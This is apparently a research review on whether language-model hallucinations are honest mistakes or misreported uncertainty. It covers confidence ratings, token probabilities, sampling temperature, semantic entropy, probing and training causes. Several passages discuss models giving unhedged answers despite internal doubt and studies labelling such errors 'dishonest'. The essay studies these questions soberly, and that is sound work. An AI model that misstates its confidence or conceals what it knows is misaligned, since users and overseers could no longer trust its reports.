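Yona and her co-authors estimate that declining to answer loses few right answers (under 5%) only when AUROC reaches about 0.95. They knew of no method that reached that level on questions requiring a lot of factual knowledge. Meyer and colleagues' results are close to that level, but 17 errors on trivia questions are too few to show that the problem is solved.

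Developers have trained models to confess deliberate violations of their rules, but the confessions didn't extend to hallucinations. Yona and her co-authors also cite this as evidence that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. But the training might have taught models only to recognise broken rules, and nothing about the limits of their knowledge.

### What stated confidence tracks

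When a model says it is 90% sure, people naturally assume it thinks its answer has a 90% chance of being right. Kumaran tested this assumption in the experiment where models could later replace their answers with "I don't know". Before choosing whether to do so, each model rated its answer in a separate prompt, for example on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Kumaran then measured how well the rating predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model would stand by it. Across eight models, four sets of questions and two versions of the prompt, the AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the model's decision than for correctness. The gap was just as large in models that reasoned before answering.

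Token probabilities, by contrast, predicted the decision and the truth about equally well in models that answered without reasoning first. In those models, they also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. This advantage did not clearly hold in the reasoning models, where stated confidence did better in four of the seven available comparisons.

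The gap alone doesn't prove much. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, even if they were honest but poor estimates of whether each answer was right. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC of 0.64) but predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance (0.49). When he instead removed the part of token probabilities that stated confidence could account for, the remainder still predicted both.

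He concludes that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects "commit-readiness", or how prepared the model is to stand by its answer. It carries some information about whether the answer is right, but less than users tend to assume.

The model may instead be estimating the truth badly, and this explanation is hard to rule out. If it overrates answers that sound familiar, it would also stick with them, so the extra confidence would predict its decisions but not whether the answers are true. A person with the same bias would be sincere in saying "I'm 90% sure". Kumaran accepts that a confidence estimate doesn't have to be accurate to count as one.

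A model's confidence rating seems to come from an evaluation it has already made, rather than being made up when someone asks. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that models automatically evaluate their answers, store the evaluation and retrieve it when asked for a rating. The stored evaluation contains information beyond the token probabilities. The paper leaves open whether this counts as introspection in a strong sense.

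So stated confidence is plausibly a report in the sense that an internal state causes it, but the words may not describe that state. Similarly, someone who says "I'm certain" in an argument may mostly be expressing a refusal to back down. This matters for the misreporting view because internal confidence isn't one quantity, and a statement can match one version of it while contradicting another. If a model says "90%" and then stands by its answer, its words fit its behaviour, and an interpretationist might call the statement sincere. But if its token probabilities put the same answer at 30%, the same statement misreports that internal signal.

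A model can be good at declining questions it can't answer but bad at judging how likely its answers are to be right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions designed to be beyond their knowledge, such as ones about invented things or events after their training. The models that declined more often weren't reliably the ones whose stated confidence best matched their accuracy when they did answer. With only 14 models, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, but it would still be risky to trust a model's percentages because it is willing to say "I don't know."

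A later rating may also reflect how the model judges its answer on rereading it, rather than how sure it was when it answered. In Kumaran's experiment, the prompts for the rating and the decision both showed the model its previous answer. Some of the agreement between them may come from the model judging the same text twice, while the token probabilities come from the moment it chose the answer. When Hopkins and colleagues asked models whether they had lied, the models did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves. The researchers suggest that a model may lack access to the cause of its own answer, but they didn't examine the models' internal workings to test this.

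If a model answers "Portland" without hedging and later says it is only 20% sure, the rating alone doesn't show that the model was already unsure when it answered. Researchers would also need to show that the rating depends on a state that was present when the model wrote "Portland", for instance by changing that state and seeing whether the rating changes.

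## Random sampling and the gap between belief and stated answer

On the honest-mistake view, a model states its best guess. How often this premise fails depends on the temperature at which the software draws each token.

### How temperature changes the answers

Before each draw, the model gives every possible token a raw score. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the software turns them into probabilities:

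P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to raising each of the model's ordinary probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 widens the most likely token's lead, and one above 1 shrinks it.

Suppose someone asks where a minor composer was born. The model gives Leipzig a probability of 0.45, Dresden 0.35 and Halle 0.20, and each name is a single token. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.2025, 0.1225 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.365, gives the middle column:

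| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | 45% | 55% | 100% |
| Dresden | 35% | 34% | 0% |
| Halle | 20% | 11% | 0% |
| Anything but the likeliest | 55% | 45% | 0% |

The formula doesn't work at zero, so there the software simply takes the likeliest token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

At temperature 1, then, the best-guess premise fails for more than half of the model's answers, and "She was born in Halle" is worded as confidently as "She was born in Leipzig". Setting the temperature to zero fixes this example but not every case. Suppose a model gives "Portland" a probability of 0.35 and the token "San" 0.40, with the 0.40 split among San Diego (0.16), San Antonio (0.14) and San Jose (0.10). Greedy decoding picks "San" and then "Diego", an answer less than half as probable as Portland.

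### Insincere, a slip, or no settled view

If these probabilities are credences, all three answers about the composer are insincere by Marsili's condition, since even Leipzig is more likely wrong than right. The mismatch between belief and answer exists whichever answer is drawn, though it is worse for Halle. The draw matters a lot on Mandelkern and Dorst's more lenient account, because they would excuse Leipzig as a best guess but not Halle.

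It still seems odd to accuse the model of choosing Halle over Leipzig when the word was picked at random. Perhaps Halle is more like a slip of the tongue. But people usually correct a slip when they hear the wrong word, and a model has the same opportunity, since it processes "Halle" before producing the next token. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) examined 111 answers in which three chat models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. None of the answers corrected the error, although the selection method made corrections unlikely to appear in the sample. A slip also requires that the speaker meant to say a different word, and it isn't clear that the model meant to say Leipzig.

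A third possibility is that the model has no settled view. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. This seems right about the birthplace, but the model's uncertainty may still be stable, with the same 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 every time. A person in that state would say "I'm not sure, maybe Leipzig". So having no settled view doesn't justify the flat answer, which implies that the speaker has one.

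### Whether the sampler is to blame

A defender of the model could argue that the sampler is at fault, because the model supplied three probabilities and a separate piece of software discarded them and printed one name. Likewise, a weather forecaster who reports a 45% chance of rain isn't responsible if the press office picks a forecast at random and announces "Rain tomorrow".

Random sampling is arguably only a partial defence of the model, but it is fairly clear that the sampler determines which city appears in the answer, while the tone comes from the model.

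Shanahan and colleagues define the simulator as the model together with the sampling software, so on their account the speaker a user meets includes both. If the model gave "Possibly" a high probability, the sampler would usually pick it. Even after the sampler picked an answer such as "Halle", the model could make "though I'm not sure" the most likely continuation. It seldom does, and Kalai and colleagues blame training and evaluation that reward guessing. The answers also remain unhedged at temperature zero, where sampling is not random.

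### Whether the output distribution is a credence

All of this assumes that 0.45 is something like a degree of belief. One reason to doubt this is that a user can change how often the model says "Leipzig" by changing the temperature, without altering the model. Temperature 1 is the setting most likely to reflect the model's own state, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Temperature also affects Yona and colleagues' faithfulness score, which relies on repeated answers. At temperature zero these answers are all the same, so every unhedged statement would count as perfectly faithful, even a wild guess.

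The distribution also mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording. Suppose the 0.45 for Leipzig is split between "Leipzig" at 0.25 and "In Leipzig" at 0.20. The most likely single wording is then "Dresden", at 0.35, so greedy decoding would produce "Dresden" even though the model gives more probability to Leipzig as the birthplace.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a measure called semantic entropy to deal with this. It groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy, or spread, of the distribution:

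SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where each c is a group of answers with the same meaning

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Counting these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording. For the composer, grouping the two Leipzig wordings lowers the entropy only from 1.36 to 1.05, close to the 1.10 that three equally likely answers would give. Most of that uncertainty is about where she was born.

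Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method on six models and five sets of questions. They drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1, had another language model judge which ones implied each other, and grouped those that did. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

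They call the errors it catches "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. This differs from the neuropsychological sense and is nearly the opposite of Kim and colleagues' usage.

Farquhar and his co-authors conclude that models are better than people thought at knowing what they don't know, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". This fits the misreporting view, since there is evidence of doubt that no single answer reveals, but the researchers needed ten answers and a second model to find it.

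Grouping answers by meaning also takes judgement. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated the model as uncertain.

A model can also spread its probability across several answers without lacking information. If asked to name any city in Saxony, it might split its probability between Leipzig and Dresden while having no doubt that both are there. Researchers call uncertainty from missing information epistemic, and uncertainty from real variety in the possible answers aleatoric. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues that semantic entropy measures only the aleatoric part. Estimating the epistemic part requires averaging over many possible versions of the model, which is very hard with billions of parameters.

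The output distribution is therefore closest to a credence when the question has one right answer, the temperature is 1 and answers with the same meaning are counted together. Even then, it might partly reflect what people tend to write.

### Asking the same question again

Shanahan and colleagues propose regenerating an answer many times to see how much it varies. This test would class the composer's birthplace as an invention, along with the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. If a false answer stays the same each time, they compare the model to someone speaking in good faith, because the wrong information is stored in its weights.

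A deceptive character could also give the same answer every time. Shanahan and his co-authors propose detecting the deception by changing the context. In their example, a dishonest car dealer lies to one buyer about a car's age and to another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows. Someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can expose the lies.

The results also depend on the sampling temperature. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if a model repeats it in all 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.8 and a single alternative with probability 0.2. The chance of getting the wrong answer 15 times in a row is then under 4%. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and the chance of 15 in a row is about 40%. So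 an answer that looks like a firm belief at a low temperature can come from a model that would give a different answer one time in five at temperature 1.

Tan and colleagues found that as models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Semantic entropy measures variation between samples, so it unsurprisingly failed to detect self-consistent errors, with AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied.

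More surprisingly, probes still worked fairly well. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same set of questions, the probes separated self-consistent errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. This might mean that the model had some doubt about an answer it never varied, in which case "good faith" would be too generous. But in one comparison, a probe did almost as well (0.81 against 0.83) when it read the activations of a different, smaller model processing the same answers. Much of the signal may therefore come from the question and answer rather than from doubt in the model that gave the answer.

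The same study casts some doubt on the idea that self-consistent errors come from false information in widely read text. Llama3.1-70B made self-consistent errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. Widespread false information should cause errors in both models, though Llama3.1-70B is also much larger and could probably answer more of the questions correctly.

A model might also repeat an answer out of habit, like a person who always picks seven when asked for a random number. Yona and colleagues note that post-training tends to concentrate a model's probabilities on its most likely answers and make it more overconfident. Shanahan and his co-authors were writing about models that had not had that training, whose stable answers were probably better evidence of stored information. Repeating the same question also can't show whether rewording it would recover the right answer.

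### How later text defends a wrong word

Once the sampler draws a wrong token, that token becomes part of the text the model continues. In their snowballing study, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens next in ChatGPT and GPT-4, both now long out of date. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether a US senator matched a description, and whether a series of flights connected two cities.

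GPT-4 began its answers with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98% of the time. A model can't work out whether a large number is prime in the single step it takes to produce one token, so the first word was often a guess. GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and then gave reasons for its wrong answers. For example, it answered that 9677 wasn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when the researchers asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9677, it answered no.

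Random sampling didn't cause these errors. The main experiment used greedy decoding, and GPT-4's error rate was hardly different (82%) when the researchers raised the temperature to 0.9.

The false factorisation is harder to call an honest mistake than the "No" before it. A test that compares a model's statements with its neutral answers would show a contradiction here, unlike with ordinary hallucinations. But the pressure to give a false factorisation came from the model's own first word, and there is no sign that the model was trying to mislead anyone.

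On obscure facts, the claims that follow a first error look less like suppressed knowledge. Sadi and his co-authors replaced the first wrong fact in each of their 111 answers with the right one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and when they asked the questions afresh, the models got only two of the 111 right. The models were elaborating on what the text already said, whether or not it was true.

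Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how uncertainty changes within long answers from Qwen3 models. The spread of next-token probabilities jumped at the first unsupported claim, then fell by half within a single token. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for the false claims that directly followed than for the first one. Larger models made fewer false claims to begin with, but one false claim raised the risk of another by more, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters.

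Suppose the sampler draws "Dresden", which has a probability of 0.35, and the model adds that the composer's father played in the court orchestra there. The model might give that detail a probability of 0.9, but only because "Dresden" is already in the text. The probability of producing both is 0.35 × 0.9, or about 0.32. Someone who measured the model's confidence at the second claim would find it high and might call the claim sincere, even though it depends on a guess that the model stated without qualification.

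### What reasoning models changed

Zhang and his co-authors found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut GPT-4's error rate from 83% to 4%, because it no longer had to begin with the answer. Reasoning models now work this way by default, so having to answer in the first word is much less of a problem. But errors could still snowball within the reasoning. Of the 58 errors GPT-4 still made, 55 included a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

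*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that reasoning models commonly get facts wrong partway through their reasoning that they get right when asked without the earlier steps. *PHRBench* (2026) finds that larger models are more likely to detect and correct a false premise as they reason, but they often still get the final answer wrong.

A model can also lose its initial uncertainty as it reasons. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b first expressed uncertainty about when a researcher had received an honour. It then suggested "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, grew more confident and gave a wrong answer. If this is typical, a confident final answer may match the model's confidence at the end of its reasoning without showing that the answer began as a guess and that the model found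 no real evidence for it.

It isn't settled whether reasoning models hallucinate more overall. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes growing evidence that they do, but also work suggesting that complete post-training can reduce hallucination. Yona and her co-authors cite studies in which reasoning models were better at expressing their confidence even while they hallucinated more.

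## Sorting hallucinations by knowledge and certainty

Probes, confidence ratings and repeated answers give mixed evidence about whether hallucinations are sincere, possibly because hallucinations aren't all alike. A model could bluff about Brenda Johnston and make an honest mistake about something else in the same tone. If so, the question has no single answer, and it matters how common each kind is.

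*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts false answers by whether the model has the correct answer stored and whether it is internally certain of its wrong answer. The table has one example of each combination, with the correct answer in brackets where there is one.

| | Certain of its answer | Uncertain of its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer stored** | Concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off "hydrogen gas" (hydrogen chloride) | Greenland's national animal is the "Arctic fox" (polar bear) |
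| **Correct answer not stored** | The football world champions are "France" (Argentina), from a model trained before the 2022 final | Brenda Johnston was born in "Portland" |

The hydrogen and Arctic fox answers are real. In both cases, a Llama model answered correctly until researchers changed the text before the question. The model gave "hydrogen gas" a probability of 0.98. Its certainty about the Arctic fox isn't reported, so the 0.3 used here is only an illustration.

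The honest-mistake and misreporting views judge the four answers as follows:

| Answer | Honest-mistake view | Misreporting view |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen gas | A slip, since the model had a better answer | A sincere error |
| Arctic fox | A failure of memory | Misreported uncertainty |
| France | A sincere error | A sincere error |
| Portland | A best guess, given in good faith | Misreported uncertainty |

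"France" is a sincere error on both views, and the dispute between them is about "Portland". "Hydrogen gas" is harder for the honest-mistake view to explain, because that view usually assumes the model has no better answer available. The example is consistent with the misreporting view, because a model can be confident of a wrong answer while not using a right one stored in its weights.

People who think sincerity doesn't apply to models would reject all eight verdicts. They might say the new prompt for the hydrochloric acid question just brought out a character who is worse at chemistry. But they could still agree that "Arctic fox" and "Portland" sound surer than the model's probabilities warrant.

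### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

*HACK* tested what Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had stored by asking each model every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. It counted the answer as stored if all six replies were right and as missing if all six were wrong. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between.

They then repeated the questions with stored answers, adding different text before each one. Some of the new prompts sounded like a nervous student asking for help. One told a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students who only needed to pass a test. Others just asked for accuracy. The models now got between 3.7% and 13.9% of these questions wrong. Llama switched from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", which does not encourage lying.

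The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, 9% to 43% of the errors on stored facts counted as certain. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) had found a similar range of 10% to 40% with two prompts, one written in the voice of a child with a school project.

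When a model answered a question wrongly with high certainty under one prompt, it was several times more likely than chance to do so under another, which suggests these errors aren't random noise. Gemma-2-27B made them about as often as the 9B version.

But "certain" overstates the model's confidence in some of them. In one example from *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Gemma's answer counts as certain although its first token had a probability of only 0.31. Its semantic entropy was zero, however, meaning that its repeated answers agreed in meaning. That answer also may not be an error. The question asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, and Gemma's answer was "species richness", which is the standard term, while the answer key had "biodiversity". In another example, the question asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The key had June Lockhart, but the model's answer was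 Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake. So two of the six examples printed in the paper are defensible answers. Such mislabeled answers may be rarer than those examples suggest, because when the *HACK* researchers checked 40 supposed hallucinations by hand, they found only one that was essentially correct.

*HACK* also tests whether the sorting by stored knowledge works. The researchers computed the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers, then added it to the model's activations as it answered new questions. This steering supplies no facts, so it should produce a right answer mainly when the model has already stored it. On trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on facts the model had stored and 5% to 7% of errors on facts it hadn't.

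The gap is good evidence that the two groups differ, but weaker evidence about what the model believed when it made the error. The model had answered all the stored questions correctly under the original prompt, so steering may have only undone some of the new prompt's effect. Most of the errors also remained after steering.

### Why *HACK* calls these errors dishonest

*HACK* describes errors on stored facts as "dishonest", a word it takes from Evans and colleagues. But their definition refers to belief, and *HACK* uses internal knowledge instead, so a model that has "polar bear" stored and states "Arctic fox" counts as dishonest.

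The argument depends almost entirely on that substitution. People often fail to use what they know. Kim and colleagues give the example of the Moses illusion, in which someone asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answers "two", despite knowing that it was Noah. The answer conflicts with what the person knows, but the person isn't being dishonest.

*HACK*'s measure of certainty also counts against the label "dishonest". If a model's output probabilities are anything like credences, the model that gave "hydrogen gas" a probability of 0.98 believed that answer. By the definition in Evans and colleagues, its answer would then be an honest statement of a false belief. "Dishonest" fits the uncertain errors better, but the fault in those is that the model left out its doubt, whether or not the right answer was stored.

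To show that the model was hiding the answer "polar bear", researchers would need evidence that the stored fact was active when it answered and that the model favoured "Arctic fox" anyway. Changing the prompt can't provide this evidence, because the change might equally have stopped the model from recalling the fact.

### Answers the model never produces

A model may also have information that six attempts, or even a thousand, would not produce. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this by how well a model ranks possible answers. For each question, K is the share of right-wrong pairs of answers in which the right one scores higher, which is the idea behind AUROC applied to a single question. The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of the answer or the model's own judgement of whether it is true, or from a probe. Gekhman and colleagues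 say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher K than any of the output scores. They chose a ranking because a probe that only recognises wrong answers might be detecting uncertainty.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It's a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the acceptable answer higher in three pairs, its verdicts on whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

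Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each. Across three small models, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best output score, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, or 7.2% by a stricter count, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though it never appeared among the model's 1,000 sampled answers.

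K measures only the order of the answers, which doesn't establish that the model knew it was a bus and said BMW anyway. The top answer, "Volvo Buses", got a probe score of 0.465, too low for the probe to treat it as probably right. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. The right answer was decodable in these cases, but there is no sign that it was available to the process that wrote the reply. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue, which is not concealment.

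The classification of the "BMW" answer also depends on the choice of measure. Its output probability puts it with the certain errors, but its probe score of 0.024 would put it with the uncertain ones. Under *HACK*'s rule, which requires six right answers out of six, the correct answer doesn't count as stored.

These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones seem to store far more facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four separate questions about it, two of which ran in the opposite direction from the original text. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band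 first played at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% with reasoning. Recall was worst for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had encoded.

So when a capable model gets a fact that is on Wikipedia wrong, it has often learned that fact. This weakens the honest-mistake view's claim that the model has no better answer. It gives the misreporting view little support, since Calderon and colleagues didn't measure how certain the models were when they failed. It mostly supports a third description, in which the model has the fact but can't retrieve it. The finding doesn't apply to the Brenda Johnston example, since she presumably has no Wikipedia page.

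### Sorting errors by rewording the question

Kim and colleagues sort wrong answers by a simpler test, which is whether any rewording of the question gets the right one. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings, and gave each wrongly answered question one of three labels:

- *Semantic illusion*: at least one version of the question gets the right answer.
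- *Expressed uncertainty*: no version gets the right answer, but the model admits doubt at least once.
- *Confabulation*: the model is wrong every time and never admits doubt.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. About ten paraphrases were enough to produce fairly stable labels. Chance-corrected agreement between these labels and those from all 30 paraphrases was about 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

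The most interesting result comes from one added instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain:

| Label | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Nearly all the errors that had looked like firm, persistent falsehoods were on questions where the model would express doubt if the prompt invited it. This is some of the better evidence for the misreporting view, because it suggests that the model could express its doubt but usually didn't. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a single "I don't know" among many versions was enough to change the label, and a model might say it simply because the prompt had suggested the words.

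Without such an invitation, models rarely express uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, about a third of the responses requested clarification or declined to answer. The rest gave an answer, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

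The models gave 75% of their wrong answers without a hedge. They hedged 27% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They mentioned the missing information or stated an assumption in only 27 of 471 attempts. Sadi and colleagues couldn't measure the models' internal certainty, but a question that doesn't identify which chief the user means gives an obvious reason for doubt, whatever the model has stored about Geronimo.

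### What older studies counted as hallucination

Kim and colleagues also tested published methods for detecting hallucinations. The seven that rely on uncertainty gave their highest average scores to expressed uncertainty (0.61 without the added instruction), followed by confabulations (0.54) and semantic illusions (0.43). They were therefore best at flagging questions on which the model would admit doubt anyway. They missed half of the few confabulations that remained when the model could say "I don't know". Methods that read activations did better on confabulations than methods that rely on wording. This fits the idea that some doubt remains inside the model when none appears in the text, but each group included only a handful of methods.

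Part of the problem is that researchers define "hallucination" in conflicting ways. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers from 2021 to 2025 with the word in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, however tentative, and most of the rest were about text that didn't match a source document. Of 24 lead authors who answered a survey, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

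This affects arguments about sincerity that rely on older results. If a study reports that a detector catches 80% of hallucinations, but counts answers like "I'm not sure, maybe Portland" as hallucinations, some of that success comes from doubt the model had already reported. The study would then overstate the evidence for hidden doubt behind confident answers. A reported fall in hallucinations is also ambiguous. If the study counted hedged errors as hallucinations, a model that had learned to hedge its errors would show no improvement, even though it had become much more honest by the misreporting view's standards.

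### From stored to believed

Nearly two-thirds of the errors in the rewording study were semantic illusions. An error gets this label if the model answers even one paraphrase of the question correctly, so the high share doesn't show that the models usually knew the answer. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered about five of the 30 paraphrases correctly (17%) and Llama about four (13%).

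Some of these successes could be luck. If a model had a 5% chance of guessing right each time, and the guesses were independent, the chance of at least one right answer in 30 attempts would be

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

Real paraphrases aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that one correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge when there are few possible answers. A model can easily guess correctly which ocean contains a trench. It is much less likely to guess an unusual surname, so if it produces the right one even once, the name is probably stored somewhere in the model.

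Even then, a model can store an answer without believing it. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition, a belief should survive a change of wording. If a model answers "Indian Ocean" once and "Pacific Ocean" 29 times, it more plausibly believes the wrong answer, Pacific, if anything. Accusing it of concealing the right answer would be like accusing someone of lying because they couldn't recall a name until a week later.

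*HACK* has stronger evidence of belief, since the models it tested answered correctly six times out of six before the prompt changed. If a person did that and then gave a stranger a different answer, we might well suspect them of lying, though much less if the stranger had only asked them to be accurate. The consistent earlier answers therefore show that the model had something like a belief, but not that it still had that belief when it gave the wrong answer.

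### Why there is no overall share of sincere errors

These results can't be added up to say, for instance, that a third of hallucinations are sincere, because each percentage is a share of something different. *HACK*'s 9% to 43% is a share of the errors that new prompts caused on questions the model could answer. The 9% in *Inside-Out* is a share of deliberately hard questions. The 36% and 4% for confabulations are shares of wrongly answered questions, sorted by what the model wrote and not by its internal certainty.

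The choice of certainty measure matters nearly as much. For Mistral on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, 42% of errors on stored facts counted as certain when measured by the probability gap between the top two tokens, compared with 20% when measured by semantic entropy.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how certain models are when they don't know the answer. In *HACK*'s figures for the same model and questions, Mistral answered about 311 of every 1,000 questions correctly in all six attempts and 642 incorrectly in all six. With more realistic prompts, it got about 28 of the 311 wrong, and about 11 of those errors were certain by token probability. Nobody sorted the 642 by certainty. Simhi and her co-authors deliberately left them out of both papers because they wanted to study errors that ignorance couldn't explain.

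The "France" and "Portland" errors belong with those 642. The share of the model's 670 errors that were certain could range from less than 2%, if it was uncertain about all 642, to 97%, if it was certain about all of them. Other work makes both extremes unlikely, since some wrong answers change with every random draw while others, including many that come from false associations, stay the same. To narrow the range, researchers would need to measure the model's certainty about every answer in a representative sample of flat, false answers to ordinary users' questions, whether or not it had the right answer stored.

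## How training produces a confident tone

A model may state a false answer confidently despite internal doubt. However often this happens, several stages of training can contribute to the mismatch between its tone and what it knows, beginning with pretraining, when it learns to predict text.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model (one with no post-training) would state falsehoods even if its training text contained none. In OpenAI's explainer, they compare the problem to labelling photos of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs because they look different, but it can't learn to identify each pet's birthday because nothing in the photo indicates the date. By this analogy, a model can learn spelling from patterns in its training text but can't work out obscure facts that way.

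Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a test mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and someone sorts them by calling a statement true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of acceptable answers to a question divided by the number of wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text. If the model has learned nothing about a group of birthdays, it can sort right dates from wrong ones no better than chance, with an error rate of 0.5, so nearly every date it writes for them will be wrong.

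For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate depends on how many appear only once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text do, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This uses a method of Alan Turing's, in which the share of a sample seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be completely new. So if a fifth of the statements appear once, about a fifth of later questions will concern people the text never covered. In full, with 99% probability,

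error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share seen once, m is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.2, m = 364 and a billion examples, the bound is about 0.19 − δ.

A model could avoid all these errors by outputting "I don't know". But the training text usually gives a date, so such a model would predict the text badly and δ would be large. The argument applies only to base models, since post-training can make a model decline to answer. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

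Kalai and his co-authors predict errors that come from missing information rather than false memories. A model that has never seen someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1/365, so whichever date it writes, it gives almost all the probability to other dates. Training text can also produce firm false answers if it repeats a myth often enough, but Kalai and his co-authors treat that as a separate cause.

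### Imitating people who know more

None of this explains the confident tone, because a model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 could still write "perhaps". It usually leaves the word out because the writers it imitates knew what they were writing about.

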